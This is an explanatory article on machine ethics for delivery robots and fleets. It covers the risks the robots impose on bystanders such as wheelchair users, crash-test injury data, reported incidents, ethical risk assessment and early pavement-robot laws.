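# Machine ethics for delivery robots and logistics fleets: regulating behaviour toward the people they affect

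## What it means to regulate a delivery system's behaviour toward other people

Delivery robots are ground robots that carry meals, groceries, parcels or medicines on pavements, on roads or inside buildings such as hospitals. On the way they meet people who have ordered nothing. Suppose a robot reaches a narrow stretch of pavement just as a wheelchair user enters it from the other end. The robot can drive on, stop, or turn round and take another street. Even if it touches nobody, either the customer will wait a few minutes longer or the wheelchair user will lose the use of the pavement.

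For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week in each of two districts of Seoul walking beside commercial delivery robots. They found that people consistently gave way and that a robot rarely moved aside first. To clear a path, the robots played either a car horn or a polite female voice saying, "Hello, I'm delivering. Let me pass by." Cheon and Shin call these findings partial, since their paper is mainly an account of a research method, and two weeks in one city are limited evidence about robots elsewhere. Still, the pattern is an ethical matter even where nobody gets hurt, because an office worker can sidestep a robot but a wheelchair user may have no room to move aside. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), a study with people who have mobility disabilities, mentions robots that blocked a dropped kerb and kept a wheelchair user from getting off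 the road.

### Machine ethics and the two senses of "regulate"

Machine ethics is the study and construction of machines whose own decisions respect moral requirements. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues distinguish it from the larger field usually called robot ethics or AI ethics, which deals with how the people who develop, make and operate robots should behave. For example, whether a company should run robots outside a hospital entrance is a question for robot ethics, while machine ethics covers how a robot already there decides, with nobody steering it, whether to wait or drive on.

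The boundary of machine ethics is not sharp, and some philosophers doubt that the term has one consistent meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* contrasts a broad usage, which might include ordinary product safety, with a narrow one, in which a system weighs the values of different stakeholders and explains its reasoning. The broad usage risks including things nobody would normally call ethics, and the most ambitious versions of the narrow one may describe machines that do not exist. For delivery robots, a modest definition is enough, and it does not imply that the machine is responsible for anything. The machine chooses among actions without a human directing it, and a moral requirement affects which one it chooses.

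A more practical gap concerns who the machine should behave well toward. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, adopts an older definition that covers a machine's behaviour toward "human users and other machines". Read literally, this leaves out most of the people a delivery robot passes in a day, including the wheelchair user on the pavement. The wording may reflect early work on medical advice, where the person affected is usually the patient whom the machine serves.

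Engineers and lawyers also use the word "regulate" differently. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) says that computer scientists in this field are mainly looking for techniques that regulate an agent's behaviour toward other agents according to a norm. In this sense, regulation limits the machine's own decisions. The limit can be a rule, which typically lists the actions open to the machine in a given context, or a constraint, which names something that must not happen. A lawyer or a city official usually means a limit on the operator, the organisation that runs the robots and answers for them, including its remote staff. That limit comes from a statute, a permit or a technical standard. The title of *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots*, an article on regulating robot behaviour by design, includes both senses.

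Neither kind of limit can replace the other. A permit condition such as "give way to pedestrians" has no effect on a robot's behaviour until an engineer has turned it into quantities that a controller can compute, such as how wide a gap to leave, how far ahead to slow down and how long to wait. No inspector is present during deliveries to supply what the engineer left out.

Limits programmed into a robot depend on the people who write and maintain them. Nallur discusses a laboratory robot that engineers had programmed with a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and points out that a small change in its code, even a typing error that didn't stop the program from running, could reverse its priorities. An operator that earns more from faster deliveries also has a reason to set the limits loosely. The operator makes decisions that no single robot makes, too, such as how many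 robots to run in one street at lunchtime. Winfield and colleagues therefore want ethical machines to be governed through technical standards, safeguards against misuse and a process for investigating accidents.

In Seoul, a ministry granted delivery robots a two-year exemption from road traffic regulations, and they have been running since July 2023. The exemption allowed the robots onto the streets, but their programming and the patience of pedestrians seem to have determined who steps aside for whom.

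### Who has agreed, and who gains

People stand in different relations to a delivery, depending on what they have agreed to and what they get out of it. Customers have agreed to the service and receive the goods. Operators chose to run the robots. They control how the system works and take the revenue.

Workers have agreed to a job and are paid for it, but they have seldom agreed to every task a robot adds. In *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) describe field staff in Seoul who followed the robots in ordinary clothes, carrying phones and controllers, and stayed out of sight while customers collected their food. Shop staff also had new work. One café owner explained that a human courier walks in and picks up the order, but when a robot comes, the owner has to carry the order outside and load it. When a worker was slow to open the lid, the app kept beeping and then somebody telephoned.

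A third party, or bystander, is someone the delivery system affects who is not its customer or operator and does not work on the delivery. Examples include the wheelchair user, a cyclist and a hospital visitor. Cheon and Shin also interviewed what they call "involuntary contributors", such as delivery riders, street cleaners, parcel couriers and people handing out leaflets. They are working, but not on the robot's delivery, so they are also third parties. One person can hold several of these roles. The wheelchair user, for example, may order dinner from the same fleet tomorrow. Bystanders are likely to meet delivery robots more often than recipients do, according to earlier research cited in *Human interactions with delivery drones in public spaces*.

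It matters morally that third parties have neither agreed to the risk nor gained from the delivery. The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes risks that people take upon themselves, risks that others impose on them with their acceptance, and risks that others impose without it. A customer accepts the chance of cold soup in return for not going out, but the wheelchair user made no such trade. The entry suggests that each person has a prima facie right (one that holds unless something weightier overrides it) not to be exposed by the actions of others to a risk of harm, such as damage to health or property.

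That right cannot be absolute. If every risk needed the consent of everyone exposed to it, any resident could veto anyone else's driving through town, and ordinary life would stop. The difficulty is to say when something may override the right. Reciprocity may be part of the answer, since a person who drives endangers a neighbour slightly and the neighbour is allowed to do the same in return.

Delivery robots fit this pattern badly, since few pedestrians will ever send a robot down somebody else's pavement. A defender of the robots could point to wider benefits. Perhaps they replace vans, or bring medicines to people who cannot go out, and so make everyone in the district better off. The encyclopedia entry does allow exchanges of different kinds of risk and benefit, provided that the whole system is equitable and works to the advantage of the person exposed. It adds that such a system may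 have to remove, or compensate for, inequalities that disease and disability cause. An arrangement that makes walkers step aside but blocks the route for wheelchair users would seem to fail this last condition, even if the average inconvenience is small.

Hermansson and Hansson, two philosophers of risk, turned these considerations into a procedure. Their model has three roles, the risk-exposed, the beneficiary and the decision-maker, and asks seven questions about how they relate. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, which applies the model to nuclear power, lists the questions, including how far the exposed people benefit, how far they decide on their own exposure, and whether they have access to the relevant information. On the narrow pavement, the customer and the operator benefit, the operator decides, and the wheelchair user knows nothing about the robot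 until they meet it. A bad outcome may be merely unlucky when one person fills all three roles, but here different people fill them, so somebody has to look after the interests of the wheelchair user, who had no say in the decision.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

The philosopher James Moor supplied the usual vocabulary for discussing how much moral reasoning a machine itself has to do. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* starts with ethical impact agents, machines whose actions have good or bad consequences whether or not anyone intended them. Every delivery robot is at least that. At the other end are full ethical agents, which have consciousness, intentionality and free will; normal adult humans are the prime example. The kinds of agent that matter for delivery robots fall between these two.

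An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, typically about safety, built into its design. Moor's examples are aircraft systems that warn pilots when they are near the ground and cash machines that check an account before paying out. A delivery robot with a motor that cannot exceed walking pace and a bumper that cuts the power on contact would also be an implicit agent, because its designers did the moral thinking beforehand. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor describes such agents as acting *from* ethics and not merely according to it. An explicit delivery robot would need to represent the relevant facts, such as that the person ahead cannot step off the kerb or that the parcel is medicine, and would need a principle for ranking its available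 actions given those facts.

The distinction is contested, as Winfield and colleagues acknowledge, and cases that don't fit clearly into either kind are easy to find. If an engineer gives a robot the single fixed rule "wait for wheelchairs", the robot recognises a morally relevant fact and acts on it, but it does not weigh competing considerations.

Another possible objection is that the designers make the moral decision in every case, even when the system is an explicit agent. Misselhorn (2022) replies in *Artificial Moral Agents* that programmers give a chess or Go program its decision procedures but cannot anticipate every move, and the program plays far better than they do. She therefore thinks it makes sense to call the system an agent. Winfield and colleagues respond differently to critics who see only "safety plus" in the ethical robots built so far. They hold that the intention behind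 an act makes it ethical. They concede that robots have no intentions, but say that the designers do and that the robot embodies them. Misselhorn's reply is persuasive for systems that learn or that search through many possible futures. It is much weaker for a robot with a dozen written rules, whose designers could in principle go through the cases one by one. In both accounts, people still chose the procedure and can be asked to defend it.

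Moor thinks we should aim for more than implicit agents, while others dispute that an ordinary robot needs a separate ethical layer (a component that checks, ranks or blocks the actions its controller proposes). Practice lagged well behind this debate in 2019, when Winfield and colleagues knew of five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all with very limited ethics and in constrained laboratory settings.

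Anyone building an explicit agent has to decide what it should count as right. Under consequentialist ethics, an action is good if it results in the most well-being. Under duty-based (deontological) ethics, an action is good if it conforms to duties or rules, such as a duty not to block another person's only way through. The designer must also decide how to build the chosen principles into the machine. In a top-down approach, engineers start from an ethical theory and write it into the program. In a bottom-up, or learned, approach, the system acquires its behaviour from data, examples or feedback.

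These choices depend on one another. In reinforcement learning, engineers train a system by rewarding and penalising the results of its actions, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes that the method therefore tends to align with consequentialism. This can put third parties at a disadvantage, because harm to one person can be outweighed by benefits to others. The encyclopedia entry on risk compares exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a rule that maximises expected utility must choose the first, even though it puts one person in far greater danger. Similarly, a delivery system that minimises total inconvenience could seriously inconvenience the one wheelchair user in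 the street so that many customers get their lunches on time.

### A fleet on a narrow pavement

A fleet is several robots that share an operator or a dispatching system. Typically, a program called the dispatcher assigns each order to a robot, a route planner picks the streets, and a controller on the robot steers and brakes in response to sensor data. Nallur describes a three-layer controller of this sort, which turns a goal such as "deliver package" into tasks and the tasks into movements. A remote human monitors the robots and takes control when one gets stuck, although in Seoul passers-by did much of this work. Problems for the wheelchair user can arise at any of these points. The dispatcher may send three robots down one street within a minute, the planner may choose a narrow pavement because it is shorter, the controller may stop the robot in a bad place, and the remote human may be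 busy with another robot.

In an invented example, a pavement is 1.8 m wide between a wall and the kerb. Three robots from one fleet meet a wheelchair user coming the other way, who needs 0.9 m to pass. Each robot is 0.6 m wide, slightly wider than the robots in one of the Seoul districts, which measure 0.55 m. Each carries either meals or urgent medicine, and each may pass, wait or detour.

A robot and the wheelchair side by side take up 1.5 m, which leaves 0.3 m to spare, or 10 cm each beside the wall, beside the kerb and between the two vehicles. They fit, but uncomfortably. Two robots abreast take up 1.2 m and leave 0.6 m, which is too narrow for the wheelchair. A single robot that stops in the middle of the pavement also blocks the wheelchair, because it leaves only 0.6 m on either side. To let the wheelchair pass, the robot has to stand no more than 0.3 m from the wall or the kerb.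 An emergency stop may therefore block the wheelchair user while people on foot can still squeeze past, even though stopping seems the safest thing a robot can do.

The robot can creep past with 10 cm to spare, stop in the middle, pull in beside the wall, wait before the narrow stretch or take another street, all without hitting anybody. A controller whose only task is to avoid collisions has no basis for choosing among these actions, but they differ in whom they burden. The choice is therefore an ethical one, even if no engineer ever thought about it and a default setting determines the action. This applies to standing still as well, since a decision not to act also has a moral dimension, as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out in general terms.

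On the pavement, an operator's interest in saving time can conflict with a pedestrian's need for a clear way home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the common ethical problems of driving in similar terms, as conflicts between private interest and the common good, such as speeding or not keeping a safe distance. It doubts that any real car will have to solve the puzzle that made self-driving cars a favourite subject of moral philosophy, in which a vehicle must run over one group of people or another.

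The choice also takes more information than avoiding a collision does. Winfield and colleagues stress that a machine has to recognise when its actions matter ethically, which means perceiving that a person is at risk and what the risk is, and that this is hard even in controlled surroundings. Detecting an object 0.9 m wide, approaching at walking pace, is enough to steer around it, but not to identify it as a person who cannot mount the kerb. The cargo matters too. If the robot carries meals, waiting means a customer's food arrives cooler. If it carries urgent medicine, waiting may do a patient much greater harm, so the case for passing is stronger. But the operator labels the parcels, and if the label "urgent" gives a robot the right of way, the operator has a reason to use it freely.

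## Who is affected, and which harms count

A wheelchair user whose way along the pavement is blocked is harmed right beside the robot, but other harms happen much farther away. A patient may wait longer because a stalled robot holds up the ambulance, and a courier may lose orders to a fleet on the other side of town. Engineers can make a robot respond to a harm only if its sensors can detect the relevant facts. Otherwise, protection has to come from a fixed design limit, such as a low top speed, or from a limit on the operator. The answers in the last column below assume ordinary cameras, microphones and contact sensors.

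| Harm | Who bears it | Could the robot detect it while operating? |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury | Pedestrians, above all small children and older people; cyclists; passengers in vehicles that brake | It can register a blow, but not an injury inside a bus |
| Blocked passage | Users of wheelchairs and mobility scooters, people with prams, blind people | It can measure the gap it leaves, but must also recognise who needs more room |
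| Being forced into traffic | People who cannot get onto the pavement, or who leave it to get round the robot | Only while the person is in view, and only if it can tell road from pavement |
| Property damage | Cities, shopkeepers, car owners | Usually, from the impact |
| Surveillance by cameras | Everyone in view | It can detect faces, but not what somebody later does with the footage |
| Noise and startle | Pedestrians, residents, guide dogs | It can measure its own loudness, but hardly a person's fright |
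| Delay to emergency vehicles | Patients and others waiting for help | It can detect a siren, but not the person waiting |
| Loss of work, or worse work | Couriers and warehouse staff | No |

### Injuries in public places

In October 2025, a delivery robot collided with a cyclist in an on-street bike lane in Jersey City. The cyclist suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone, according to the bicycle and pedestrian resource centre of New Jersey's transport department (NJDOT BPRC). The robot, an Avride machine operating for Uber Eats, appeared to start leaving at once, but a bystander stopped it. The centre treats the collision and injuries as fact, but fault is still undetermined. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, reported in July that the cyclist planned to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company.

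A month before the Jersey City crash, CBS News reported that a man with cerebral palsy had collided with a delivery robot in West Hollywood, California, while riding a mobility scooter. The press report is good evidence that they collided but not of who caused it, because it is not an official finding.

The evidence for further injuries in Los Angeles is much weaker. The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles*, a May 2026 entry in an incident monitor, attributes physical injuries to robots from Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, including a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone. The software-generated summary contradicts itself, later stating that the underlying article describes no actual harm and is about humanoid robots. The cyclist's injuries also match the Jersey City case so closely that the entry may describe the same crash in the wrong city. They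 should not count as a separate confirmed case.

Two other claims are in dispute. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* describes a lawsuit by a parking attendant, then 73, at Arizona State University in Tempe. She alleges that on 22 September 2023 a Starship robot reversed into her lower leg as she walked behind it and knocked her down, and that a remote worker either failed to intervene or steered it into her. Kurir's *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene*, a Serbian press article, says a police report records a cut about 10 cm long on her arm. It also reports Starship's defence that she contributed to her own injuries and already had some of her health problems. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* covers the second claim, by a man in Chicago who said he tripped over a Serve robot in autumn 2025 while trying to catch a bus, and needed stitches.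 Serve told reporters that he had walked away with no visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him.

The case with the most reported injuries happened in Tallinn, Estonia, at about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026. A Starship robot delivering for Bolt drove onto a pedestrian crossing in front of a city bus. The driver braked, the bus hit the robot, and passengers fell. The municipal bus company, TLT, said up to nine people were injured, according to Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026). The severity of their injuries is unclear. ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* reports that nobody requested an ambulance when the driver asked, that the bus continued its route, and that one passenger later complained about their health.

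TLT said the driver and other road users had confirmed the red light. Starship came close to conceding the point. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reported its chief operating officer as saying that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system, that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position, and that a light sensor had not worked properly. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026), he also said that Starship robots had crossed the same junction successfully more than 4,000 times.

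The two companies disagree about what happened next. TLT said the robot drove away. Starship said its remote staff moved it to the kerb, where it stayed for about ten minutes. The staff saw the bus leave and no police or rescue vehicles arrive, so they assumed the matter was settled. By Starship's account, people had fallen in the bus and nobody looking through the robot's cameras realised it. The police are investigating.

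Near misses leave even less evidence. MacGregor and Young, in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, cite a five-day study on Northern Arizona University's campus in 2021 that documented 40 dangerous near misses between robots and pedestrians and 60 interactions of moderate risk. The robots were at fault in most of them.

### What a collision does to a child

None of these reports includes a measurement of how hard a robot hit anyone. For *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) measured impacts on dummies at a Swiss car-testing centre. A rail system drove a mobility device for people with impaired legs at constant speed into a child dummy and a male adult dummy. The child dummy was 1.05 m tall and weighed 15 kg, about the size of a three- to five-year-old, and the adult dummy weighed 81.5 kg. Empty, the device weighed 60 kg and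 stood in for a delivery or cleaning robot. With a dummy passenger it weighed 133 kg, comparable to an occupied powered wheelchair. It struck the dummies with a flat nylon plate.

The tests used speeds of 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 m/s. The highest is roughly the closing speed when a robot and a pedestrian approach each other at 1.5 m/s each. At that speed, the child's estimated risk of serious chest injury was 32.4% with the 60 kg vehicle and 50.8% with the 133 kg vehicle. Only the heavier vehicle struck the child's head, with a 14% risk of serious injury. The 50.8% figure is for a vehicle carrying a rider, not a delivery robot. But 32.4% is still well above the 20% that car-safety assessors regard as the limit, and they consider 5% acceptable.

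At 1.5 m/s and below, the tests showed no significant risk of serious injury to the child's head or chest. The adult's shin was more vulnerable to slow impacts. Again with the heavier vehicle, the estimated risk of a fracture was 7.7% at 1.0 m/s, 14.9% at 1.5 m/s and 33.2% at 3.1 m/s. For people over 70, Paez-Granados and Billard estimated the fracture risk at 1.68 times the baseline for men and 1.89 times for women.

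Even in low-speed collisions, the dummies hit the concrete hard enough to make a serious head injury more likely than not in 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy and 1 of 3 with the adult. A dummy cannot put out a hand or recover its balance, so these trials show how bad a fall can be, but not how often a push causes one.

Paez-Granados and Billard fitted a collision model to the head impacts to cover other masses and speeds. In the model, the robot's mass has little effect on the risk above 20 kg, and the risk falls substantially only below 10 kg. The risk of a skull fracture in a child aged between 3 and 12 reaches 5% at a closing speed of 1.41 m/s. Replacing a hard plastic surface with a rubber one lowers the standard head-injury score by up to 93%.

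Delivery robots already on the streets of Jersey City weigh up to 25 kg and can travel at five miles an hour, or 2.2 m/s. If a child walks towards one at 1.1 m/s, the closing speed is 3.3 m/s, slightly more than in the fastest crash tests. The robot is lighter than the test vehicle, but according to the model, that would hardly reduce the harm if it struck the child's head. Unlike the test vehicle, however, the robot would normally brake first. The injury probabilities for children are also uncertain, because data on injured children are scarce and Paez-Granados and Billard had to scale the probabilities from adult data.

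Whether a robot brakes depends on what it detects, and it can miss ordinary objects. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) put public cleaning robots through safety tests in Germany. One test checked whether a park robot's camera detected a five-year-old child, standing and squatting, and the leg of a charcoal grill. The camera missed the grill. The testers also drove the robot into a device that imitates the human body and measures force. The robot's target speed in autonomous mode was only 0.3 m/s, but under remote control it went faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force, so human control is not necessarily safer.

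### Blocked pavements and broken glass

In 2019 a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh crossed a busy junction and found a delivery robot blocking her way onto the pavement. By her account, which Policy Options quotes, she was still in the street when the traffic light turned green. Nothing hit her, so the incident would not appear in a log of collisions. A robot that simply stops when someone is in front of it would behave this way. To avoid trapping the person, it would have to recognise that they are still in the road and that it is blocking their only way out, and then move.

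Blind people may trip over a robot or damage a cane on it, and a guide dog may struggle to find a way round. A controller could keep the robot well away from anyone carrying a white cane, if it recognised the cane. Keeping a wide gap from everybody would be more dependable, but a narrow pavement may not have room for it.

Property damage is easier to establish. In March 2026, a Serve robot in Chicago's West Town and a Coco robot in Old Town shattered glass bus shelters within a week of each other. Security footage shows the Serve robot rolling straight into a side panel. Two city departments confirmed both crashes, and the operators have to pay for the repairs. The OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage*, another software-generated summary, states that no injuries were reported. The glass can be replaced, but a robot that does not stop for a glass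 panel might not stop for someone waiting behind it.

### Harms that happen elsewhere or later

Cameras help a robot avoid people, but they also record them. Any harm comes later, when somebody stores, searches or shares the footage, and the robot can't predict this from its surroundings. NJDOT BPRC describes a sidewalk survey in Hoboken, New Jersey, in which the robots may not store personal information. Such a limit works without the robot having to detect anything. However, preventing injury can conflict with protecting privacy. Paez-Granados and Billard want automated systems to label people by age or gender to identify vulnerable pedestrians, within data-privacy guidelines. A robot that did this would take more care around children, but it would also collect more information about everyone it passed.

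Noise involves a similar conflict. Pedestrians hear a horn or a recorded voice like those in Seoul as a demand to move, but a silent robot gives blind pedestrians no warning. A robot could use a microphone to measure street noise and adjust its volume, but the microphone would not reveal whether a sudden announcement had frightened someone.

The evidence on emergency vehicles comes from robotaxis. In December 2025 more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco during a power cut and needed human assistance, which slowed the emergency services. Delivery robots are smaller, and one person could probably drag most of them aside, but a fleet that depends on the same network or remote staff could stop all at once, including on crossings and in hospital entrances. The person harmed would be the patient waiting for the ambulance, who never encounters a robot.

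Many deliveries begin in a warehouse, where workers have less freedom than passers-by to avoid the automation that affects them. Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, cite figures showing that serious injury rates between 2016 and 2019 were 50% higher at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without. This does not prove that the robots caused the difference, since Amazon may have put them in its busiest buildings. The pace of work is one plausible explanation. Staff were reportedly under pressure to pack hundreds of boxes an hour while a system tracked their productivity. If pace is the cause, a robot that works perfectly could still contribute to injuries by raising the speed that managers expect of the people beside it.

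Hosseini, Nyholm and Le Blanc (2024) interviewed 23 engineers, technology advisers, managers and floor workers for *The Ethics of Developing, Implementing, and Using Advanced Warehouse Technologies*. Nine kinds of effect came up in the interviews, including effects on health, job security, privacy, control over one's own work and a say in how the technology is introduced. Most interviewees had thought little about ethics, so asking the people who build and install a system is a poor way to find all its harms, even though they know best how it works.

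Couriers may lose orders as well as good working conditions. The loss would appear in their earnings but not in the robot's data, so only an employer, an operator or a government could address it.

### The benefits claimed for third parties

The available figures do not directly show that delivery robots replace car and van journeys. Supporters often argue that they do, which would give everyone in the street cleaner air and less traffic. NJDOT BPRC, apparently drawing on an optimisation study of robots and vans by Klar, Arvidsson and Rudmark, reports that robots can cut operating costs by up to 57% and energy use by up to 42%. Lower costs benefit the operator first. Energy savings benefit others too, but the 42% figure is a best case and does not measure how many car journeys were avoided. A robot that takes an order from a bicycle courier, for example, replaces no car journey. Evidence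 for the supporters' claim would have to compare how orders were delivered before and after the robots arrived.

Delivery robots can also help blind pedestrians. In April 2026 Coco announced that it would send its robots' obstacle reports to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people that has been downloaded about 90,000 times. *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (Gioino, 2026) describes how the system classifies each obstacle a robot meets and gives it an expiry time, perhaps six hours for a fallen e-scooter and a week for building work. The next robot to pass checks whether the obstacle is still there. The app speaks a warning when the user is about 10 m away, and users can report that the way is clear.

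The design is sensible, but the evidence consists of statements by the two companies, and no one has yet measured whether users have fewer accidents or go out more. A study could also check whether the app warns them about parked delivery robots. Coco's chief executive also says that the company's map data showed three places in the Abbot Kinney area of Venice Beach where dropped kerbs would connect the whole neighbourhood for wheelchair users, and that Los Angeles then built them. Outsiders could verify this claim more easily.

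These benefits matter because they go to some of the people the robots burden. If they are real, they partly answer the complaint that third parties bear risks and get nothing in return. They do not offset every harm, since a new dropped kerb in Venice Beach does not help a wheelchair user in Chicago who finds a robot parked on one.

### Why "do no harm" is not yet an instruction

A designer might want to give the robot one simple rule, the doctor's rule to do no harm, which ethicists call the principle of nonmaleficence. In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) understand it as a duty to avoid directly causing harm within some scope of responsibility. It forbids harming one person for the sake of many others, so it would protect the wheelchair user even if harming that person would get lunch to a hundred customers sooner. They consider it a minimum for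 robots in healthcare, but show that a designer must settle many questions before a machine can follow it.

The designer has to decide which effects count as harms. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps someone's toe causes brief annoyance, but a shop-floor cleaning robot that knocks away an elderly person's walking stick may cause a serious injury. Hutler and colleagues propose a "harm ontology", a structured catalogue that links features of objects to the vulnerabilities of particular people. One of them is building it as a graph that a robot can search after its cameras have identified the people and objects present. Danger then depends on both the object and the person. For example, a stopped robot that pedestrians can walk around blocks a wheelchair user.

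Setting the threshold for harm is harder. If every inconvenience counts, the robot can hardly operate, because nonmaleficence does not let it offset an inconvenience to one person with a benefit to another. If only injuries count, the robot in Pittsburgh did nothing wrong. A workable list of harms has to include blocking someone's passage but exclude making an able-bodied walker take a half-step to one side. The designer cannot derive that boundary from sensor readings.

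The designer must also decide how far the robot's responsibility reaches. Hutler and colleagues give the example of a care robot that cannot climb stairs. It cannot be responsible for preventing an accident on the floor above, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it detects the accident. They use "responsible" to mean that the robot's programming has to take an outcome into account, without implying blame. In Tallinn, the injured passengers were inside another vehicle and were thrown down when its driver braked. Limiting the robot's responsibility to physical contact would exclude them. That seems too narrow, since drivers predictably brake for an object that appears in front of them, and traffic lights exist partly to prevent this. A wider boundary would require the robot to anticipate how other people will react to it.

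Another question is whether the robot must prevent harm or only avoid causing it. Nonmaleficence traditionally covers causing harm, while helping people falls under a separate duty of beneficence. A delivery robot that rolls past someone whose fall it did not cause therefore does not violate nonmaleficence. But the distinction becomes unclear once the robot has begun an action. Hutler and colleagues argue that a surgical robot that fails to remove a sponge has caused the infection that follows, although the failure is an omission. By the same reasoning, a robot that drives onto a dropped kerb and then stands still is causing the obstruction, and has to move to stop causing it.

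The same question applies to what a robot should do after a collision. An official told ERR News that Estonia requires the operator to alert the emergency services if it can recognise, for example through a camera, that someone has been hurt. It is fair to tie the duty to what the operator can recognise, but this could reward an operator for not looking. Hutler and colleagues argue that people may not hand a task to an autonomous robot unless they can reasonably believe that it will respect the obligations they would have had themselves. A human courier who knocked down a cyclist would have to stop and see whether the cyclist needed help, so an operator that sends a robot instead should make sure that somebody checks. Hutler and colleagues allow that their principle may not apply where a robot cannot do significant harm, but the crash tests suggest that many delivery robots can.

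They also argue that designers should not settle all of this alone. In their view, the trade-offs a robot may make, such as between facial recognition and privacy, are a political question for democratic institutions.

### Ethical risk assessment on the pavement

A design team can use ethical risk assessment to work through these decisions for one robot in one place. British Standard BS 8611, published in 2016, gives guidance on how to do this. As Winfield and Winkle (2020) explain in *RoboTed*, the standard defines an ethical harm as anything that threatens people's psychological well-being, or the well-being of society and the environment. An ethical hazard is anything that could cause such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. The standard lists 20 hazards and risks, including deception, loss of privacy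 and loss of employment. The assessment also covers physical harms.

The team first identifies hazards, then judges how serious each risk is and looks for ways to reduce it. Winfield and Winkle demonstrate this on an imaginary robot teddy bear. They make the bear's crawling audible because people might trip over it, and remove its child-minding function because parents might rely on it too much. They rate each risk as high, medium or low. For a delivery robot, rating likelihood and severity separately is better, because with a single rating a rare but grave collision and a frequent small indignity could both come out as "medium".

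The three rows below apply the method to the invented 1.8 m pavement, where the wheelchair user needs 0.9 m to pass. The ratings are illustrative.

| Hazard | Affected person | Likelihood | Severity | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot stops in the middle and leaves 0.6 m on either side | Wheelchair user | High | Medium; high if they have to use the road | Wait outside the narrow stretch until it is empty; in an emergency stop, stand within 0.3 m of the wall or kerb |
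| A child steps out of a doorway in front of the robot | Small child | Low | High | Limit speed to 0.3 m/s; cover the front in soft rubber |
| A recorded voice asks the wheelchair user to let the robot pass | Wheelchair user with no room to move aside | High | Low | Switch the request off here and have the robot give way |

The likelihood in the first row is high assuming that the robot stops where it is whenever it detects someone, and so blocks almost every wheelchair user it meets. The speed limit in the second row comes from the crash-test model. If the child walks at 1.1 m/s, the robot can travel at only about 0.3 m/s to keep the closing speed below 1.41 m/s. The hazard in the third row injures nobody, so a conventional safety assessment would probably omit it, but it belongs here because the definition of ethical harm includes psychological and social well-being.

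The severity ratings are the weakest part. Winfield and Winkle call the process subjective and note that many psychological hazards have no agreed measures. They advise teams to consult a wide range of potential users. For a delivery robot, that range has to include people who will never use it. An engineer may rate the recorded voice as a minor annoyance, but someone who hears it twice a day may disagree.

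The team also has to check whether the mitigations conflict. Suppose the narrow stretch is 30 m long. The robot gets through in about 14 seconds at 2.2 m/s but takes 100 seconds at 0.3 m/s, which gives a wheelchair user much more time to arrive from the other end. Slowing down to protect the child makes a blockage more likely, so the team must assess the first row again. It might allow a higher speed where there are no doorways, or add a place where the robot can pull in. If neither works, the team can take this street off the robot's map, just as Winfield and Winkle dropped the child-minding function.

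## What laws and city permits require

When a team takes a street off its robot's map, the city may already have closed that street to robots, or it may have no rule about them. In spring 2026, councillors in Glendale, California, wanted to know where the delivery robots on their pavements had come from. Restaurant Business reported that officials told them the city had no ordinance or safety standards for the machines and that nothing in the law prohibited them. The robots were therefore allowed by default. In Seoul, by contrast, the robots ran under an exemption from road traffic regulations.

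### Pedestrian, vehicle or machine

Legislators wrote most traffic law for pedestrians and vehicles with drivers. A delivery robot on a pavement is neither, so where it may go depends on how the law classifies it. Motor vehicles generally may not use the pavement at all, while pedestrians may go wherever people walk, at any pace, and stop more or less at will. Lawmakers who want to allow the robots have tended to start with the rules for pedestrians and add exceptions.

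In 2017, Florida gave delivery robots, which American laws usually call "personal delivery devices", the rights and duties of pedestrians on pavements and crossings. Under section 316.2071 of the Florida Statutes, a robot must still yield to human pedestrians and must not unreasonably interfere with them or with traffic. A person must control or monitor it, and its owner must have at least $100,000 of liability insurance.

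As introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in 2023, the bill SB 1982 would open every pavement, crossing and public road in the state to delivery robots. The robots would have to be capable of complying with pedestrians' rights and duties and of coming to a controlled stop, and they would have to avoid blocking any right of way.

Japan has a separate category with much the same effect. Since April 2023, its Road Traffic Act has recognised "remotely operated small vehicles", which may be up to 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high and travel at up to 6 km/h. They must follow the rules for pedestrians and give way to people on foot. Operators must notify the prefecture's public safety commission in advance but do not apply for a permit.

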